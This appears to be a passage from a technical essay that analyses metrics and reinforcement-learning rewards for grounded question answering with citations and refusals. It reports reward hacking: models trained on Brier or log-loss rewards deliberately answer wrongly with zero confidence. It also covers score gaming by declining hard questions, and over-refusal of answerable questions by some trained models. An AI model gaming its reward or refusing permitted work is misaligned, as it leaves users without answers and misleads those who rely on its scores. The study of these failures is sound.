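The answer part gives credit only for claims in the reference answer that the passages also contain. Suppose the reference answer has three claims and the passages contain two of them. A response that gives one of those two, and adds the third from memory, scores 1/2. It would have scored 2/3 on the older measure, which ignored the passages. Song and colleagues calculate precision as the sum of these scores over the answerable questions that the model answered, divided by the number of all the questions it answered. Recall is the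 same sum divided by the number of answerable questions. The answer part is the F1 of precision and recall.

The refusal part averages two F1 scores, one with refusing as the positive class and one with answering as the positive class. The citation part is the F1 of ALCE's citation precision and recall.

Constant policies, which respond the same way to every question, show what these numbers are worth. In the QAMPARI test set, whose questions have lists of answers, 295 questions are answerable and 705 are not. A program that always refuses has a precision of 0.705 and a recall of 1 on refusals, which gives an F1 of 0.83. Its F1 on answering is 0, so its refusal part is 0.41. With nothing for the other two parts, its Trust-Score is 0.14. The same calculation for all three of the main test sets gives:

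| Policy | ASQA (610 answerable, 338 not) | QAMPARI (295 answerable, 705 not) | ELI5 (207 answerable, 793 not) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuse: refusal part | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Always refuse: Trust-Score | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Always answer: refusal part | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Refuse at random, at the true rate: refusal part | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Refusing at random scores higher than always answering or always refusing. If a share u of the questions is unanswerable and a program refuses that share at random, its two F1 scores are about u and 1 − u, which average 0.5. A refusal part below 0.5 therefore does not show that a model can tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

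Some real systems behaved like these programs. Llama 2 7B, with two worked examples in its prompt, refused every QAMPARI question and scored 0.138. A version of Llama 2 13B that answered every question from memory and attached citations afterwards scored lower, at 0.103. Neither system had judged whether the passages contained an answer.

### Citation scores that reward answering less

The citation part covers only the questions a model answers. Suppose a model's citation F1 is 0.9 on 20 easy questions and 0.5 on 80 hard ones, all of them answerable. If it answers everything, its average is 0.58. If it declines the hard questions, the average rises to 0.9, although its citations have not improved.

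In an extreme case from Song and colleagues' results, Llama 3 8B answered 1.5 percent of the ASQA questions, or about 14 of 948. It got 0.865 for citations and a Trust-Score of 0.394. When the same model answered 78 percent of the questions from memory and a search program added the citations, its Trust-Score was 0.381. The first version ranked higher even though it was almost useless to anyone with a question, since nearly two-thirds of the questions were answerable.

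The remedy is to divide citation recall by the number of answerable questions, as the Trust-Score already does for answers. In the invented example, declining the 80 hard questions would leave citation precision at 0.9 but cut recall to 0.18, so F1 would fall from 0.58 to 0.30.

The answer part has the opposite bias. Song and colleagues explain that its recall measure favours models that answer too much. They trained Llama 3 8B with and without examples of refusals. Without them, the model answered every ASQA question, and its answer part rose from 0.539 to 0.565. The refusal part fell by more than that, so the total fell from 0.69 to 0.59.

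### When the score becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning makes a model's higher-scoring responses more likely, so a scoring loophole that barely affects a leaderboard can change how the model responds to every question.

The Brier penalty has such a loophole. It is a sound measure of confidence when the answers are fixed, but in training the model also chooses the answer. If the model has a chance p of being right and states p as its confidence, its expected penalty is p(1 − p), or 0.21 when p is 70 percent. It can avoid any penalty by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0. Log loss, which penalises a wrong answer without limit as confidence approaches 100 percent, has the same loophole.

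In July 2026, Tan, Lin and colleagues tested this in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on several rewards and measured its accuracy. HotpotQA supplies source texts and asks questions that need facts from more than one. The modified version removes two of the texts at random, which makes a question harder if either was relevant. DeepMath is a set of maths problems without passages. An honest answer has a higher expected reward than a deliberately wrong one only when the model's chance of being right is above the threshold in the second column.

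| Reward | Honest answer pays above | HotpotQA | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0% | 65.7% | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Log loss only | never | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier only | never | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and log loss | 65% | 64.7% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and twice Brier | 50% | 65.1% | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
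| Correctness and Brier | 0% | 65.0% | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% |

Models trained with log loss or the Brier score alone had an accuracy of at most 0.03 percent on every set. Adding a point for correctness prevented this collapse in accuracy only when the point was large enough relative to the confidence penalty. Suppose a model answers correctly with probability p and reports p as its confidence. With twice the Brier penalty, its expected reward is p − 2p(1 − p), or p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is between 0 and one-half. With a single Brier penalty, the expected reward is p², which rises from 0 as p increases.

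Tan and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to the model giving up on questions it would probably get wrong. Two of their findings support this. On the modified HotpotQA, doubling the Brier penalty cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. The trained model also sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

The break-even points don't fully predict when the model gives up. On BigMath, another maths set, it got 32 percent of the hard problems right with the correctness reward. Doubling the Brier penalty should have made it give up on most of them, but it still got 32 percent right. On DeepMath it gave up on easy problems too, although some of them must have been worth attempting. The model may have learned one habit for each set instead of judging each problem. It was right on more than three-quarters of BigMath's easy and medium problems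 taken together, but on only about half or fewer of DeepMath's problems at every level. Tan and colleagues leave open exactly when the behaviour appears.

They also count "Unknown" as a wrong answer. In a task confined to the passages, "Unknown" would be the right answer when a necessary text is missing, so some of the accuracy "lost" on the modified HotpotQA consists of answers the model should not have given.

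### Joining correctness and confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) introduced the reward in the last row of the table in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They call their method RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty. This is twice the score from averaging the penalty for wrong answers over all thresholds. Damani and colleagues prove that expected reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be correct and states its true probability of being correct. The proof extends to other proper scoring rules with bounded penalties, if the credit for correctness is large enough. No fixed credit is large enough for log loss, because its penalty is unbounded.

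Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. The paragraphs included both relevant ones for a third of the questions, one for another third and neither for the rest. On the ordinary test, which includes all the evidence, this model answered 62.1 percent of questions correctly, compared with 63.0 percent for a model trained on correctness alone. Its calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the model trained on correctness alone.

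Calibration error is closely related to the reward, so the results on six unseen question sets are more informative. On those sets, RLCR had a calibration error of 0.21 and slightly higher accuracy than the model trained on correctness alone, whose error was 0.46. Part of this benefit is available without changing the reward. On HotpotQA, a separate classifier trained to judge the correctness-only model's answers reached a calibration error of 0.07.

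RLCR rewarded a correct answer even when both relevant paragraphs were missing, which encourages a model to answer from memory rather than from the passages. To fit this task, it would have to give the point for correctness only when the passages also support the answer. The stated confidence would then be the chance that an answer is both correct and supported.

### Training for grounded answers

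*Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (Sim, Pala and colleagues, 2025) presents Ground-GRPO, which rewards answers, citations and refusals directly. The first of its two training stages uses 300 answerable questions. Each statement that contains a reference answer earns 0.5, and its citation adds or subtracts another 0.5. The second stage uses 3,000 questions, half of them unanswerable. A refusal in nearly the standard wording earns up to 1 if the question is unanswerable. Any attempt at an answerable question earns 0.5 on top of the credit for its statements. A response in the wrong format earns no credit for its content but can earn up to one point for including the required formatting tags.

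A false answer never loses points under this reward. Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever the chance that the question is answerable is above 1/(1.5 + C), where C is what the model expects to earn for its statements and citations if it is. A model with more correct, well-cited statements to make can therefore answer when it is less sure that the passages contain an answer. With one such statement, C is 1 and the threshold is 40 percent. With three, the threshold is 22 percent.

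That may be what happened to the version of Llama 3.1 8B without long-reasoning training. At first it refused nearly every question in the three Trust-Score sets, answering only 1 to 4 percent. After training it answered all of them, and the refusal parts of its score were 0.39, 0.23 and 0.17, the same as for a program that always answers. Gemma 2 9B ended up with the same three values.

Training raised the Trust-Scores of models that reason before answering by 11.5 points out of 100 on average, compared with 7.0 for ordinary models. But the Trust-Score measures the same three things that the training rewarded, and the training questions came from the same three collections as the test questions. A fourth test set, ExpertQA, at least has different questions. All three reasoning models improved on it, by 6 to 19 points. Of the three ordinary models, one gained 22 points and the others lost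 3 and 9. Sim and colleagues do not report false abstention rates separately.

*GRACE* uses a gated reward, in which a response in the right format earns 0.5 points, and another point if the model correctly chooses between quoting evidence and declaring the evidence insufficient. Only a response that correctly chose to quote evidence can earn more, based on how closely its quotation and answer match the reference. If these extra points average C, answering has a higher expected score than declining when the probability that the question is answerable is above 1/(2 + C), which is at most one-half. As with "1934 [2]", a wrong answer to an answerable question earns more than declining it.

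The training data came from HotpotQA and the research-paper questions in QASPER. For half the examples, the researchers removed any passages with the supporting evidence and substituted distracting passages from the same dataset. In the test, a separate model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judged the responses, so the results don't depend on the word matching used in the reward:

| Model | QASPER: answerable, correct | QASPER: unanswerable, declined | HotpotQA: answerable, correct | HotpotQA: unanswerable, declined |
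|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 78.8% | 42.2% | 89.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 74.3% | 74.9% | 91.6% | 66.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 70.6% | 30.7% | 27.4% | 89.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 70.1% | 74.5% | 88.9% | 44.6% |
| Trust-Align 8B | 9.7% | 97.6% | 22.6% | 88.7% |

Qwen improved on both answerable and unanswerable HotpotQA questions. On QASPER, it declined far more of the unanswerable questions but lost 4.6 points on the answerable ones. These figures don't separate wrong answers from false abstentions, so either could explain the loss. Llama's missed abstentions on HotpotQA rose from 11 to 55 percent as it switched from mostly declining to mostly answering. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data gave Llama a slightly better balance on HotpotQA, at 87.5 and 50.5 percent. Each result comes from a single training run.

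The last row shows a model that Song and colleagues trained to do well on the Trust-Score, using about 19,000 pairs of better and worse responses. It got few answerable questions right on these two sets, which *GRACE* attributes to excessive refusal. The prompts differed from its training prompts, which may have made its results worse. Even so, the model's high Trust-Score did not translate into good results on other questions with another judge.

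### Varying the reward for abstaining

A payoff reward can give abstentions a fixed value, as in TruthRL, which gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) later subtracted half the Brier penalty from each of these scores, using the average probability of the words in the response as the model's confidence. A wrong answer therefore scores −1 or less, whatever the confidence, while an abstention never scores below −0.5, so a model gains nothing by answering wrongly on purpose.

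They also made the value of an abstention depend on the other responses to the same question. During training, the model produces a group of 32 responses to each question. Each abstention earns 0.48 if seven of eight answers in its group are wrong and loses 0.48 if seven of eight are right. This discourages the model from declining questions it usually gets right.

The test supplied five Wikipedia passages per question. One of the three headline measures, which Zhang and colleagues call truthfulness, is the share of questions that the model either answers correctly or declines, so always abstaining would score 100 percent. Their published figures allow a fuller breakdown for Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions:

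| Model or policy | Right | Wrong | Declined | Truthfulness | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.5% | 36.6% | 36.0% | 63.4% | −9.1 |
| TruthRL | 33.7% | 19.4% | 46.9% | 80.6% | 14.3 |
| CalibraRL | 26.5% | 12.1% | 61.4% | 87.9% | 14.4 |
| Always abstain | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

CalibraRL cut the original model's errors by two-thirds and lost hardly any right answers. Compared with TruthRL, it gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, by about the same number. The two therefore score about the same at an error penalty of 1, and CalibraRL scores higher only at larger penalties. Above a penalty of about 2.2, always abstaining would score higher than either. With Llama, the pattern was the same on all three test sets, and right minus wrong averaged 21.8 for CalibraRL and 21.9 for TruthRL. With Qwen2.5-7B, CalibraRL had a clearer advantage, 20.9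 against 15.4.

The trained models' calibration error was 31 percent lower on average than the original models'. But that figure covers only the questions each model answered, and the trained models may have answered different ones. Zhang and colleagues did not label which questions the passages could answer, so we can't tell how many of the extra abstentions were false. The reward also didn't depend on whether the passages supported an answer, so an answer from memory received the same reward as one from the passages.

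### Checking the reason for a refusal

A model can decline correctly for the wrong reason. If it replies to Question B that the passages don't say when the Orrin Bridge opened, it is right to decline but has misread Passage 1. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, April 2026) rewarded the explanation for declining separately. Declining an unanswerable question earned 0.3, and correctly naming what was missing earned another 0.7. On answerable questions, a correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention −1.

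They first trained Qwen2.5-3B on 4,600 written examples, then applied the reward to maths problems, some of which lacked a necessary condition. Neither the reward training nor most of the tests used supplied passages. A small model checked the explanations during training, and a stronger one, o4-mini, checked them in the main test:

| Training | Answerable, falsely declined | Unanswerable, declined | Unanswerable, declined with the right explanation |
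|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Written examples only | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| Examples and reward, no credit for explanations | 17.2% | 64.5% | 50.2% |
| Examples and full reward | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| The same, no penalty for false abstention | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |

Most of the improvement came from the written examples. Giving credit for explanations raised the share of correct explanations by 5 points, but false abstentions rose by 3 points. Without the penalty for declining answerable questions, false abstentions nearly doubled compared with the original model. The version trained without that penalty had the best results on unanswerable questions, so anyone testing only on those would have chosen it.

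On Abstain-QA, a benchmark that Liang and colleagues did not train on, the fully trained model declined 40.1 percent of the unanswerable questions, up from 30.0. False abstentions rose from 15.3 to 16.8 percent. The improvement extends beyond the training material, but it is much smaller than in the main test.

### A minimal scorecard

A single score is useful for ranking, but the figures it combines should appear next to it, along with the same figures for three simple policies: always answering, always abstaining, and keeping the model's responses but citing every supplied passage for every statement.

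Suppose a test has 100 questions, 60 of them answerable, and supplies five passages with each question. A model answers 54 questions, giving one statement and one citation in each answer, and 45 of those answers are correct and supported. It declines ten answerable questions and 36 unanswerable ones. When made to answer every question, it gets 48 correct. For simplicity, one passage is enough to support each correct answer, and the payoff does not include citations.

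| Measure | Model | Always answer | Always abstain | Cite everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions with a correct, supported answer | 75% | 80% | 0% | 75% |
| False abstentions | 17% | 0% | 100% | 17% |
| Missed abstentions | 10% | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| Payoff per question, L = 1 | 0.36 | −0.04 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Payoff per question, L = 4 | 0.09 | −1.60 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Citation recall | 0.80 | 0.46 | none | 0.83 |
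| Citation precision | 0.80 | 0.46 | none | 0.17 |

Always answering scores best on the first two rows, always abstaining scores best on the third, and citing everything gives the best citation recall. No constant policy does well on all of these measures. The payoff counts every unsupported answer as an error, and comparing the two values of L shows how much of the model's lead over always abstaining depends on the penalty.

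For a model trained on one of these measures, the scorecard should include a column for the same model before training. The scores should come from questions outside the training collections and a grader that was not used in the reward.
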